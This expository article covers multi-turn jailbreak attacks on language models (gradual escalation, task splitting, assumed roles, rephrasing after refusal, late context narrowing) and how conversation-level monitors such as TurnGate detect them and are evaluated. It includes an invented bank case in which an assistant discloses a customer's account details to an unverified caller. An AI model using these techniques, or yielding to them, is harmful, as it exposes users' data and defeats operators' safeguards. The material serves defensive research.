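# Detecting multi-turn attacks on language models and verifying that mitigations worked

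## Multi-turn attacks and why single-message filters miss them

A multi-turn attack is an attempt to get forbidden output from a language model by spreading the request, or the preparation for it, over several messages. Each message can look harmless on its own. The harm comes from the messages and answers combined, so a filter that checks them one at a time has little evidence of an attack.

### Parties and terms

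The target model is the language model that answers the user's messages and that an attacker tries to misuse. The developer trained that model. The operator is the organisation that runs a product built on it, such as a bank with a customer-service assistant. A monitor is any system that reads a conversation and scores or flags it. It can be a small classifier, a second language model with instructions, or a probe of the target model's internal activity. A turn here is one message from either side, so a question and its answer make two turns, or one exchange. Many papers count the pair as a single turn.

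In a June 2024 post, Microsoft defined a jailbreak as a technique that can cause a system's guardrails to fail, which may lead the system to violate its operator's policies. A technique that gets a bank's assistant to disclose information against the bank's own rules therefore counts as a jailbreak, even if the information isn't dangerous in general.

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 conversations, of which 10 are attacks, and flags 8 of the attacks along with 20 of the 990 harmless conversations. Its recall, the share of real attacks it flags, is 8 in 10, or 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations it flags, is 20 in 990, about 2%. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real attacks, is only 8 in 28, about 29%, because harmless conversations far outnumber attacks.

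The attack success rate is the share of attacks that end in the harmful outcome. If 12 of 50 attacks succeed, the rate is 24%. This figure means little without knowing how many attempts the attacker had and who or what judged the outcome. With three independent tries at the same odds, an attacker would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.76³, or 56%. *TRACE* (2026), a study of safety training, counts an attack as successful if any turn succeeds, which gives a long conversation more chances than a short one. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a framework for comparing attacks under fixed conditions, found that the measured rate changed substantially with the judge, because judges use different thresholds to separate partial progress from success.

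### The main families and their traces

According to *THRD* (2026), the attack families all involve partial compliance that accumulates. In gradual escalation, the user begins with general questions and asks for slightly more each time, building on what the model has just written. *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails* (Microsoft, 2024) describes a well-known form called Crescendo and reports that it usually needs fewer than ten turns. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta and Masoudi (2026) ran automated Crescendo attacks on 200 harmful objectives, and the 149 confirmed successes had a median of three user messages. Gradual escalation shows up in a transcript as drift, with user messages that depend on the assistant's last answer and answers that grow more specific in one direction.

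A user can also split a task and request each part as a separate, ordinary-looking job. The evidence is then mostly in the assistant's answers, which fit together into something the model would have refused to write in one piece. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports, from attackers' own prompt logs, that some attackers split tasks across separate sessions. In those cases, no single transcript contains all the parts.

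In an assumed-role attack, the user claims a position or sets up a fiction that would make the answer appropriate. The transcript then contains an unverified claim, followed by requests that depend on it.

Rephrasing after a refusal is the easiest multi-turn attack to spot in a transcript, because the refusal is followed by a request for the same thing in other words or for another stated purpose. But some interfaces let a user edit an earlier message and continue from there, and automated attack tools do something similar. The tests in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) allowed up to ten such "backtracks" per attack. The remaining conversation may show no refusal, and the operator would find it only in a log that keeps the abandoned branches.

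A late request can put earlier harmless material to harmful use. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) calls this pattern "context narrowing", where only the last user message turns the conversation toward harm. That message often means little by itself because its key words refer to earlier turns.

Real attacks mix these patterns, so the families work better as a checklist than as exclusive labels. Such a checklist can also help a model detect attacks. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a study based on Italian-language attack dialogues, GPT-5 detected jailbreaks better when its prompt included a taxonomy of techniques.

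The user types all of these attacks. Microsoft's April 2024 post distinguishes them from poisoned content, where a third party hides instructions in an email or document and a well-meaning user asks the assistant to process it. Links can also carry hidden instructions. In a separate post, Microsoft reported over 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, written to make assistants remember the company as a trusted source. In such cases the user is a victim, and a monitor that scores only the user's typed messages will miss the attack. Microsoft defends against poisoned documents differently, by marking outside text so that the model can separate it from instructions. The company says this cut the attack success rate from more than 20% to below what its tests could detect.

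### An invented example: the bank's assistant

In a hypothetical case, a bank runs a chat assistant that can open customer records. A caller wants the account details of another customer, an elderly woman, and has no right to them.

In exchange 1 the caller asks how families can help an older relative with banking, and the assistant describes the bank's services. In exchange 2 the caller identifies the woman as a relative and asks which form would let someone else act on her account, and the assistant names the form. In exchange 3 the caller asks how long registration takes. In exchange 4 the caller asks whether the assistant can discuss the relative's account today, and the assistant declines because it may discuss the account only with the account holder or a registered helper. In exchange 5 the caller says they sent in the form last month and asks what a registered helper may see, and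 the assistant lists the account number, the balance and recent payments. In exchange 6 the caller asks for those details, and the assistant supplies them.

Suppose the bank's filter reads each user message alone and blocks plain requests for another person's data. Messages 1 and 3 are questions about services. Message 2 contains a customer's name but is only a request for a form. Message 4 is a question about permission that honest relatives often ask, and message 5 is a question about a helper's rights. Message 6 obtains the data, but it contains no name, account number or mention of a second customer, so the filter passes all six messages. A similar filter on the assistant's answers would do no better, because the assistant routinely gives rightful customers their account numbers and balances.

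The evidence is in how the messages relate to each other. Right after the refusal in exchange 4, the caller made the one claim that would remove the reason for it, and nobody checked that claim. The claim also fits badly with exchange 2, because a person who sent in the form last month would hardly need to ask which form it is. Neither point proves fraud, since a daughter with a registered form might have forgotten its name and typed much the same messages. Only checking the bank's register would distinguish her from the caller. A well-built system would do this in ordinary software before the model could open the record, but the example assumes that this bank's system does not. The assistant's answer in exchange 6 is the harm-enabling turn, the first that, once delivered, gives the caller enough to do the harm.

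Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at Cisco, told Tabuchi (2026), in *AI "Falls" When You Keep Talking to It* (in Japanese), that attackers had abused Meta's AI support bot to take over Instagram accounts and had gained more than a million dollars. Her account is second-hand, and she did not say whether the attack took several turns.

### From message filters to conversation filters

Microsoft had the same problem as the bank in its own products. It explained in an April 2024 post that standard prompt filtering could not detect Crescendo at first, because no single prompt was a threat and keywords were not enough. Microsoft then widened the input filter to cover the whole prior conversation. It reported that this "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo" even without better detectors, but gave no figures. It also added a separate detection system trained on adversarial examples,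 which it calls AI Watchdog, because an attacker's instructions have more difficulty influencing a system outside the conversation.

However, more context does not help every detector. Sheta and Masoudi tested one that compares the gradient an input produces inside a model with the gradient typical of unsafe requests. It was best at distinguishing human-written attacks from real, harmless conversations when it scored one user message at a time, and it got worse as it took in more history. They attribute this to dilution, in which the harmless turns obscure a sparse signal. A monitor therefore needs to use the conversation without averaging the attack signal over the harmless turns.

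*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, August 2024), a study from the data company Scale AI, tested four published defences on versions of Llama 3 8B against human attackers. Experienced red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had a plain chat window and 30 minutes per attempt. Up to three of them tried each of 240 harmful behaviours, and human reviewers and a GPT-4o classifier checked the successes. The red teamers succeeded on 70.4% of the behaviours against one defence, CYGNET, for which the original paper had reported 0% under automated attacks. Against the three open-source defences, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated single-turn attacks combined. Of the successes on the 240 behaviours, 91.62% needed more than one turn.

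The study's public dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, contains 537 conversations with 2,912 user prompts. It includes only successful attacks, some of them from a separate biosecurity test, so the rate of over 70% applies to the 240 behaviours, not the 537 conversations. Li and colleagues also warn against comparing people and programs directly. The people had several attempts and could adapt, which may account for part of the gap that seems to be due to the number of turns. The researchers added no guard model or other filter, so the result concerns the models' own resistance.

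Earlier work reported that "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts a model's internal states when harmful output is on the way, cut the success rate of unseen single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* reports that 54.2% of automated multi-turn Crescendo attempts against a model with this defence still counted as successes. A language model judged the attempts, and its verdicts did not always match the paper's own definition of success.

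### Cisco's 2026 comparison

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn testing on 15 closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all, and together the models received 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations. Both authors work for Cisco, which sells security products, and Cisco's summary of the study presents the findings as input for one of those products, Cisco AI Defense. *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) later announced an addition to the same product.

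Attack success rates ran from 2.19% to 64.91% on single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% on multi-turn attacks. Seven of the 15 models show the pattern:

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
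| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning both scored about 34% on single prompts, but Nova 2 Lite was the least exposed model in the group under multi-turn attack and Grok was the most exposed. Nova Micro, the weakest model on single prompts, resisted multi-turn attacks much better than Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's three Nova models were the only ones to do better against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts, as SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* also shows. A buyer who ranked these models by single-turn scores would have put several of them in the wrong order for multi-turn resistance.

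Attack success depended more on the model than on the type of attack. Averaged across models, success rates ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for assumed roles. Within each of the five attack families that Conley and Chang analysed, success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points.

Small differences between models are less reliable. The usual 95% margin for a rate *p* measured on *n* attacks is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks per model and a rate of 11%, the margin is nearly 3 percentage points either way. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 at 11.16% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 13.53% could therefore be due to chance. The true margin is probably wider because several attacks share a conversation.

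The Cisco study has larger limitations. Cisco's team chose the prompts partly for their difficulty and tested base models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. Conley and Chang reused existing success labels without rechecking them. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang said that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it", which is plausible, but the study did not measure it. The single-turn and multi-turn sets also differ in content, so the difference between a model's results on the two sets cannot be attributed to the multi-turn format alone. *MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer to isolating that effect because it compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same harmful aims. It found that the advantage of the multi-turn attacks grew with the number of turns.

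### The order of work

To stop such attacks, a team first has to define the event it wants to prevent. For the bank, that event is the disclosure of one customer's data to someone with no right to it, however the conversation led there. The team then needs a monitor that can detect from the conversation so far that the event is approaching, and a rule for intervening before the answer in exchange 6 reaches the caller. Preferably, the rule would not turn away the daughter who has a registered form.

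A block in the log does not prove that the mitigation worked, because the caller may get the same data two messages later by another route. To check, the team replays the recorded conversation with and without the mitigation, has a second model judge whether the data leaked, and tries new attacks that adapt to the block. The team then reports the result to the bank as operator, including the error rates of both the monitor and the judge, and tells affected users what happened to their conversation or data.

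## Defining the event to detect and the turn at which to step in

A monitor for the bank could look for an attempt, where a caller tries to obtain another customer's data; a success, where an answer has disclosed the data; or sufficiency, where the pending answer, together with everything before it, would give the caller enough to do the harm. Datasets often merge these events, although they can occur at different points in a conversation and call for different responses.

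### Attempt, success and sufficiency

An attempt is defined by what the user is trying to do, and a reader can often recognise it from the user's messages alone. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, GPT-5 received only the user's side of each dialogue and recognised up to 78.0% of the jailbreak attempts. The score did not depend on whether the target model had complied. *TERM* (2026) measures how early a monitor raises an alert. It uses the same kind of label and warns that these labels identify attack prompts but do not establish that the responses were harmful.

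Success depends on the model's answer, so the measured success rate varies with the judge's criteria, as *JailMeter* (2026) also points out. Sufficiency depends on the answer together with the earlier ones. An answer can supply the last missing piece of a harmful plan and still look harmless on its own.

Some labels combine these events. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), a study of content moderation, labels a conversation positive if either the user's intent or the content is harmful. That may suit a team that wants to find every conversation worth reviewing. But a refused request for a customer's data and a leak of that data would get the same label, so the bank could not use a monitor trained on those labels to distinguish the two.

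The choice of event also changes the error counts. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences with jailbreak prompts from public sources. One was a monitor that reads the user's accumulated messages, and they had to choose its stopping rule themselves. It flagged 306 of 2,526 conversations in which the attack succeeded and 523 of 3,474 others, which appear to be failed attacks. If the event is a successful attack, recall is 12%, the false-positive rate is 15%, and 37% of the flags are correct. If the event is an attempted attack, and assuming that all 6,000 conversations were attacks, the same 829 flags are all correct and recall is 14%.

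An attempt alone rarely justifies ending a conversation, because honest users write similar messages. On *TRACE*'s five-step scale, a "harmful direction" leads to a cautious, limited answer, and only a disguised or open request for harm leads to a refusal. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that use tools, compares interventions at the same point in a conversation and selects the least restrictive one that prevents the harm. The options include a warning, a clarifying question, an approval step and a block. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) recommends a similar series of escalating responses, with extra authentication well before the end of the session.

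At the bank, checking the register would stop the caller and barely inconvenience the daughter who has a registered form. After a leak, refusing no longer helps, so the bank has to protect the account and tell the customer.

### The harm-enabling turn

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built a dataset and a monitor around sufficiency. They count a user message and its answer as one turn, so their turn numbers correspond to exchanges in the bank example. At turn *t* the monitor receives the history *h* that the user has already seen, the new question *q*, and a candidate answer *r*, which the target model has written but not yet delivered. For a harmful goal *g*, Suff(*h*, *q*, *r*; *g*) equals 1 if the three together are enough to achieve the goal, and 0 otherwise. The harm-enabling turn is then

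*t*\* = the smallest *t* at which Suff = 1, or ∞ if there is no such turn.

In the bank example, the answer in exchange 5 only names the kinds of data a helper may see, so *t*\* = 6. The caller's unverified claim in that exchange already gives the bank good reason to step in.

Several benchmarks for agents, meaning models that carry out actions, mark both points. *StepSafe* (2026) has annotators mark the first action that reveals preparation for harm, the first that is itself unsafe, and the first that brings about the harm. *PASTABench* (2026) gives a monitor full credit if it names the right risk and interrupts at or after the earliest signal but before the turn that triggers the harm. *MobileGrail* (2026), which covers agents that operate phones, also separates the two points, labelling a preparatory action "safe" even when there are already sufficient grounds to block it. For the bank,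 the window for interruption would open at exchange 5.

A monitor that receives only the user's messages cannot locate the harm-enabling turn. It can at best estimate it from how the assistant usually responds. If two callers type the same six messages, the assistant might disclose the data in exchange 6 of one conversation and ask the caller to visit a branch in the other. The monitor receives identical input in both cases, so it must give the same verdict and be wrong about one of them. The monitor that Pratap and colleagues tested also received only the user's messages, and it flagged the successful attacks slightly less often than the others.

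The check should therefore run after the target model has written the answer, so that there is something to examine, and before the user receives the data in it. This means that an operator that normally shows answers word by word has to hold each one back until the check finishes. If the assistant can also transfer money or delete files, the check has to run before it takes those actions.

*THRD* instead evaluates each answer after delivery and raises the risk score for the next turn. The reasoning is that a single partly helpful answer rarely completes an attack, and that this design avoids filtering every answer before release. This could work well for the slow build-up in exchanges 1 to 5, but it would be too late in exchange 6, because the answer that completes the attack would already have been delivered.

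### What a wrong decision costs

Shen and colleagues treat the monitor's task as a stopping problem. At each turn the monitor either passes the answer or blocks it, and the first block ends the dialogue. The monitor's overall value *J* is the average over dialogues of these amounts:

| Outcome | Contribution to *J* |
|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue passed to the end | +*u*<sub>ben</sub> |
| Attack blocked exactly at *t*\* | +*u*<sub>hit</sub> |
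| Attack blocked before *t*\* | −*c*<sub>early</sub> × (1 − *φ*) |
| Attack not blocked by *t*\* | −*c*<sub>miss</sub> |
| Harmless dialogue blocked | −*c*<sub>fp</sub> |

*φ* is the credit for an early block, between 0 and 1. Shen and colleagues evaluate with three versions of it. The strict version gives no credit, the linear version gives the turn of the block divided by *t*\*, and the third squares that fraction. If the bank's monitor blocked at exchange 3, the credit would be 0, 0.5 or 0.25, respectively.

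The paper leaves the weights as symbols, so an operator has to supply them. Suppose a timely block scores 1, a miss scores −4, and an early block scores between −1 and 0, with the penalty shrinking linearly as the block gets closer to exchange 6. A block at exchange 5 then scores −(1 − 5/6), or about −0.17. If the monitor waits and has a probability *p* of catching exchange 6, its expected score is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4, which exceeds −0.17 only if *p* is above about 77%. A bank with a less reliable monitor should step in at exchange 5.

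*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) rewards early alarms, which this formula penalises. It defines a compliance point as the first turn at which at least two of three classifiers flag the answer as harmful, then measures how many turns before that point the alarm came, with a longer lead counting as better. Its system had an average lead of 1.06 to 1.20 turns across three benchmarks. Under the strict version of *φ*, an alarm one turn early would get no credit. But a longer lead can come with more false alarms. Removing the component that accumulates evidence over turns increased the lead on the main benchmark from 1.11 to 1.49 turns and raised the false-positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%.

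Linear credit also depends on the pace of the conversation. A block one exchange too early earns 1/2 if *t*\* is 2 and 5/6 if *t*\* is 6. This matters especially for synthetic data. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026), for instance, uses a language model to lengthen attack dialogues by inserting exchanges before the failure. An alarm one exchange early would score higher on the lengthened dialogues without being any more useful.

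### The dataset and the training of TurnGate

To train a monitor on this event, Shen and colleagues needed dialogues with a known *t*\*. Their Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID) starts from 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests, half about chemistry and half about cybersecurity. For each harmful request, an automated attacker called CKA-Agent splits the goal into innocent-looking questions and searches a tree of possible conversations. When a branch leads to refusals, the attacker gives it lower priority and returns to an earlier point. The dataset has twenty dialogues per request, for a total of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues. The harmless dialogues are hard negatives, which means they cover similar topics with similar vocabulary but have an innocent purpose.

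A language model judged at each turn whether the conversation so far was sufficient to achieve the harmful goal, and each harmful dialogue ends at the first turn where it was, *t*\*. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked that the conversation was sufficient at *t*\* but not one turn earlier. Shen and colleagues split the data by original request, so no request appears in both training and test data.

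TurnGate, the monitor, is a version of Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. It reads the history, the question and the candidate answer, and outputs a single symbol for pass or block. It was first trained on individual turns labeled with the correct decision, with errors weighted more heavily where the formula assigns a larger reward or penalty. The second stage was reinforcement learning on recorded dialogues. This stage credits each decision with its own reward plus a discounted share of the rewards at later turns, while a separate penalty keeps the model close to its first-stage version. The reward adds *u*<sub>ben</sub> for every harmless turn passed, whereas the original formula adds it once per dialogue, so long harmless dialogues carry more weight in training.

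### Results on recorded dialogues

On the test data, TurnGate blocked 41.4% of attacks at the exact turn and 40.9% too early, and it missed 17.7%. It never blocked 83.4% of the hard negatives. The table compares it with other monitors, including two earlier designs that judge the user's purpose without seeing the candidate answer.

| Monitor | Sees candidate answer | Harmless passed | Exact turn | Early | Missed |
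|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | yes | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Qwen Guard 8B | yes | 86.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2, simple prompt | yes | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, Sequential Monitor | no | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Intention Analysis | no | 2.3% | 31.7% | 63.8% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, whole-dialogue labels | yes | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
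| Qwen3-4B, turn labels, equal weights | yes | 93.0% | 16.3% | 9.8% | 73.8% |
| TurnGate after first stage only | yes | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate | yes | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

TurnGate's recall is 82.3% when the event is defined as "blocked by the time of harm" and 41.4% when it is defined as "blocked at the right turn", so anyone who quotes either figure needs to say which event it refers to.

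The same caution applies to the weak results of the guard models. Llama Guard checks for unsafe content in its own list of categories, and it was not trained to recognise when harmless-looking pieces combine into something harmful. Its 99.8% miss rate shows that it is unsuited to detecting this event, but is little evidence of how well it detects the content it was trained to find.

Reinforcement learning, the second stage, reduced misses by 20.2 percentage points. Early blocks rose by 13.1 points and exact blocks by 7.1, so most of the gain came from stopping more attacks too soon. Shen and colleagues attribute the benefit to more accurate decisions about the turn, but that explains only part of it. The linear score of 0.602 on attacks implies an average credit of 0.46 per early block, so early blocks typically came somewhat less than halfway to the harm-enabling turn.

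They also write that training on whole-dialogue labels always underperforms turn-level training, but their own results contradict this. Their summary measure combines the pass rate on harmless dialogues with the linear score on attacks. The model trained on whole-dialogue labels scored 0.568, while the one trained on equally weighted turn labels scored only 0.361. Turn-level training did better once it also weighted errors by their severity, which raised the score to 0.610. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.699.

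Access to the answer was not enough either. With GPT-5.2, the Sequential Monitor missed far fewer attacks than the simple prompt did, even though it was given only the user's questions. It also blocked twice as many harmless dialogues. This comparison does not isolate the value of access to the answer, because the two prompts set the model different tasks, and the main results include no version of TurnGate trained without the answer. The case for giving the monitor the answer therefore depends more on the logic of the definition than on these measurements.

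Whether TurnGate is the best choice depends on how the outcomes are weighted. TurnGate scores about 0.08 per dialogue and the model with whole-dialogue labels about −0.12 if we use the values from the bank calculation, add a gain of 1 for passing a harmless dialogue and a penalty of 1 for blocking one, and assume equal numbers of attacks and harmless dialogues. If the penalty for a miss is more than about 8.4, the model with whole-dialogue labels scores higher because it misses half as many attacks. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so the penalty for a miss would have to be far larger than that to justify blocking 39% of similar-looking harmless dialogues.

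The 1,200 test dialogues also cover only 60 harmful requests (15% of 400), with 20 dialogues for each, so they provide less evidence than 1,200 independent dialogues would. If the dialogues were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 41.4% would be about 3 percentage points. If dialogues with the same goal always had the same outcome, it would be about 12. The true margin is somewhere between the two.

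### New domains and live attackers

Shen and colleagues also trained TurnGate on one subject and tested it on the other. After training on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. After training on cybersecurity, it missed 41.2% of the chemistry attacks, compared with 11.8% for a version trained on chemistry. Shen and colleagues call the loss moderate, and TurnGate still had the best summary scores among the monitors compared in this test. But a miss rate that more than doubles is serious for an operator, and a bank could not assume that a monitor trained on chemistry and cybersecurity would recognise fraud.

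In the live tests, the attacker questioned the target model with the monitor in place, choosing each question based on the answers and blocks so far. It had five attempts per goal with a budget of one round and 25 with a budget of five. TurnGate forced the attacker to make more attempts, but the attack success rate still rose from 0.26 with one round to just under 0.68 with five. At the largest budget, the rate was nearly 0.77 against Intention Analysis and close to the undefended level against Qwen Guard.

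Some of that rise would occur even if the attacker learned nothing, because it had more chances. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends giving the unchanged request as many tries as the attack. This would show how many goals the attacker could reach by repeating the plain request. The public code, Graph-COM's *TurnGate*, includes scripts that run the live attack with and without the monitor, so other teams could add this test.

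At the largest budget, TurnGate also lowered the success rate in 10 of 12 harm categories from three other benchmarks. *TurnGate* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the project's web page, reports reductions of up to 45% for illegal goods and 40% for physical harm. Malware and hacking was one of the categories that did not improve. Shen and colleagues suggest that the unchanged categories are far from the technical attacks in MTID, but this explanation hardly fits malware and hacking, which is close to one of the two training subjects. The monitor also helped when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced GPT-5.2 as the target model, and somewhat less against a different automated attacker.

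### Who decides what is sufficient

The definition assumes that someone can tell when a user has enough information, which depends on what the user already knew. A trained chemist needs fewer steps explained than a beginner does. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) accounts for this in its theory by measuring how much more confident an attacker becomes in a forbidden conclusion over several interactions. A defence then has to limit that increase for a whole set of possible starting beliefs. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that *t*\* can vary with the attacker's knowledge and the choice of judge model, and they describe their labels as empirical estimates. An operator that adopts the definition should write down how much knowledge it assumes the user has, because otherwise two reviewers may mark different turns in the same conversation.

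It is unclear whether the judge received the conversation history, because the prompt printed in the paper has fields for the harmful goal and the assistant's response but none for the history. If the judge received only the latest response, it would tend to mark the turn at which a single response fulfils the goal, which may come later than the turn at which the responses together fulfil it. The second check covered the accumulated conversation and should have caught some of these cases.

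In the paper's own example of an attack, the user asks about the security of cryptocurrency transactions and, in the third message, says openly that the purpose is a phishing site. A filter applied to that message alone would have a fair chance of stopping the attack, so the example is of little use for understanding attacks in which no message reveals the purpose.

In MTID, the attacker's goal is known because the researchers chose it, but real users' goals aren't labeled. The harmless dialogues in MTID have *t*\* = ∞ because they were developed from a harmless request, and the second check covered only the harmful ones. One dialogue labeled harmless begins with the sociology of drug trafficking and ends with an explanation of why predictable migration leaves gaps in border enforcement. A GPT-5.2 monitor blocked that answer, which counts as a false alarm and probably was one. But the label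 follows from the purpose of the original request, and nobody had to decide whether the answer would help a smuggler.

For chemical weapons, the same answer may be dangerous whoever receives it. But at the bank, the daughter with a registered form and the fraudulent caller may receive identical data after nearly identical messages. The information is sufficient in both conversations, though only one is an attack. No monitor can tell which from the text alone, however well it recognises sufficient information, so the bank also needs the register.

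Human attackers may also behave differently from CKA-Agent. The human-written dialogues that Sheta and Masoudi describe include obfuscation, injected instructions and special output formats, as well as gradual information gathering. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that TurnGate may have learned patterns in its simulated attacker's behavior, and they suggest adding more varied attackers and human testers.

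Finally, the formula ignores what happens after the first block. An early block may force the daughter to phone the bank and waste an afternoon, or she may rephrase her question and get her answer, but the formula assigns the same penalty to both outcomes. An attacker can rephrase too. TurnGate missed 17.7% of attacks in recorded dialogues, but in live tests, where the attacker could continue after a block, attacks succeeded more often than that even at the smallest budget.

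Late detection has no value in this scheme either. The harmful dialogues in MTID stop at *t*\*, so a monitor that would recognise the attack one message later never sees that message. At the bank, however, an alarm just after exchange 6 could still let staff freeze the account before any money moved.

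## Classifying the whole conversation

A monitor can recognise the attack in exchange 6 at the bank only if it also has the earlier exchanges. An operator can send the full transcript to a general language model with instructions to look for attacks. The operator can also send the transcript, or a summary of it, to a guard model, which is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A third option is to train a two-level classifier that encodes each turn separately and then looks for patterns across the turns.

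Adding conversation history made the detector that Sheta and Masoudi tested worse, but *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports a clear gain for its own detector, JDPI. The test counted a conversation as flagged if JDPI flagged any of its turns. When JDPI scored each user message alone, it missed 6.3% of attacks and flagged 51.2% of harmless conversations. When it also had the user's earlier messages, those figures fell to 4.2% and 22.0%. The percentages fit a test set of 142 attacks and 82 harmless conversations. In that case, the history let JDPI catch three more attacks and raise 24 fewer false alarms, so it helped mostly by showing that ambiguous messages were harmless.

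### Prompting a general language model

A prompted monitor needs no training data, and the operator can change its rules by editing the prompt. The simplest version reads the transcript and the candidate answer and decides whether to block. The Sequential Monitor, a lightweight design by Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025), reads only the user's messages and judges all of them together each time a new one arrives. Leaving out the answers shortens the input and lets the check run before the target model answers the new message.

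Shen and colleagues tested both versions with three language models on their dataset, MTID.

| Model | Full transcript: harmless passed | Full transcript: attacks missed | User messages only: harmless passed | User messages only: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.3% | 70.8% | 89.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.9% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.6% | 78.7% | 64.8% | 41.2% |

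GPT-OSS-120B showed the trade-off already described for GPT-5.2, with fewer missed attacks but more blocked harmless dialogues, while the small Qwen3-4B showed the reverse. With GPT-5.2, the Sequential Monitor had the best summary score of any prompted monitor, 0.516, but this was still well below TurnGate's. The design shortens the input, but on this dataset it needed a large model to catch even half of the attacks.

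The wording of a monitor's prompt can affect its accuracy as much as the choice of model. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with four prompts on 10,054 single messages, some with instructions hidden in outside text. Depending on the prompt, the detection rate ranged from 11% to 93% and the false-positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. The most sensitive prompt flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. If a monitor answers only yes or no, the operator can't trade misses against false alarms by moving a threshold, as they could with a classifier that outputs a score.

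### Guard models with transcripts, summaries and lists

Llama Guard missed nearly every attack on MTID, but it does much better when the harmful content is explicit. In Fomin's tests, it flagged 97.4% of plain harmful requests and only 28.9% of jailbreak prompts.

On MTID, Shen and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to summarise each dialogue and gave the summary to a guard model, but this did not help. Llama Guard still missed 99.0% of the attacks. Qwen Guard missed 81.5%, slightly more than with the transcript, and also blocked more harmless dialogues. This is unsurprising because a guard model that looks for explicit content is unlikely to flag a faithful summary of innocent-looking questions.

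Another approach is to retrain the guard model on conversations. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) lists two examples. AprielGuard was trained on multi-turn conversations with written reasoning, and MindGuard was trained using clinical risk categories and a label for each turn.

In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) retrained three guard models on 779 conversations in different formats. One version of each model read the full conversation. The others read only the user's messages, as a list with hyphens, a numbered list, or Python-like code. The lists cut the input from over 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to between 173 and 288. The table gives each version's average recall over three training runs on SafeDialBench, a set of multi-turn attacks.

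| Guard model | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

The 93.8% is the paper's headline result, but the same model caught only 33.6% when the messages had numbers instead of hyphens. Nemotron's recall with hyphens ranged from 42.6% to 90.1% between training runs. Results that vary this much with punctuation and training run are a poor basis for a live monitor. Kim also doesn't report a false-positive rate for SafeDialBench, and a model that flagged every conversation would have 100% recall. The only false-positive rates come from a single run of Llama Guard on a smaller test, where it caught 98% of the attacks and flagged one or two of the 93 harmless conversations, depending on the format.

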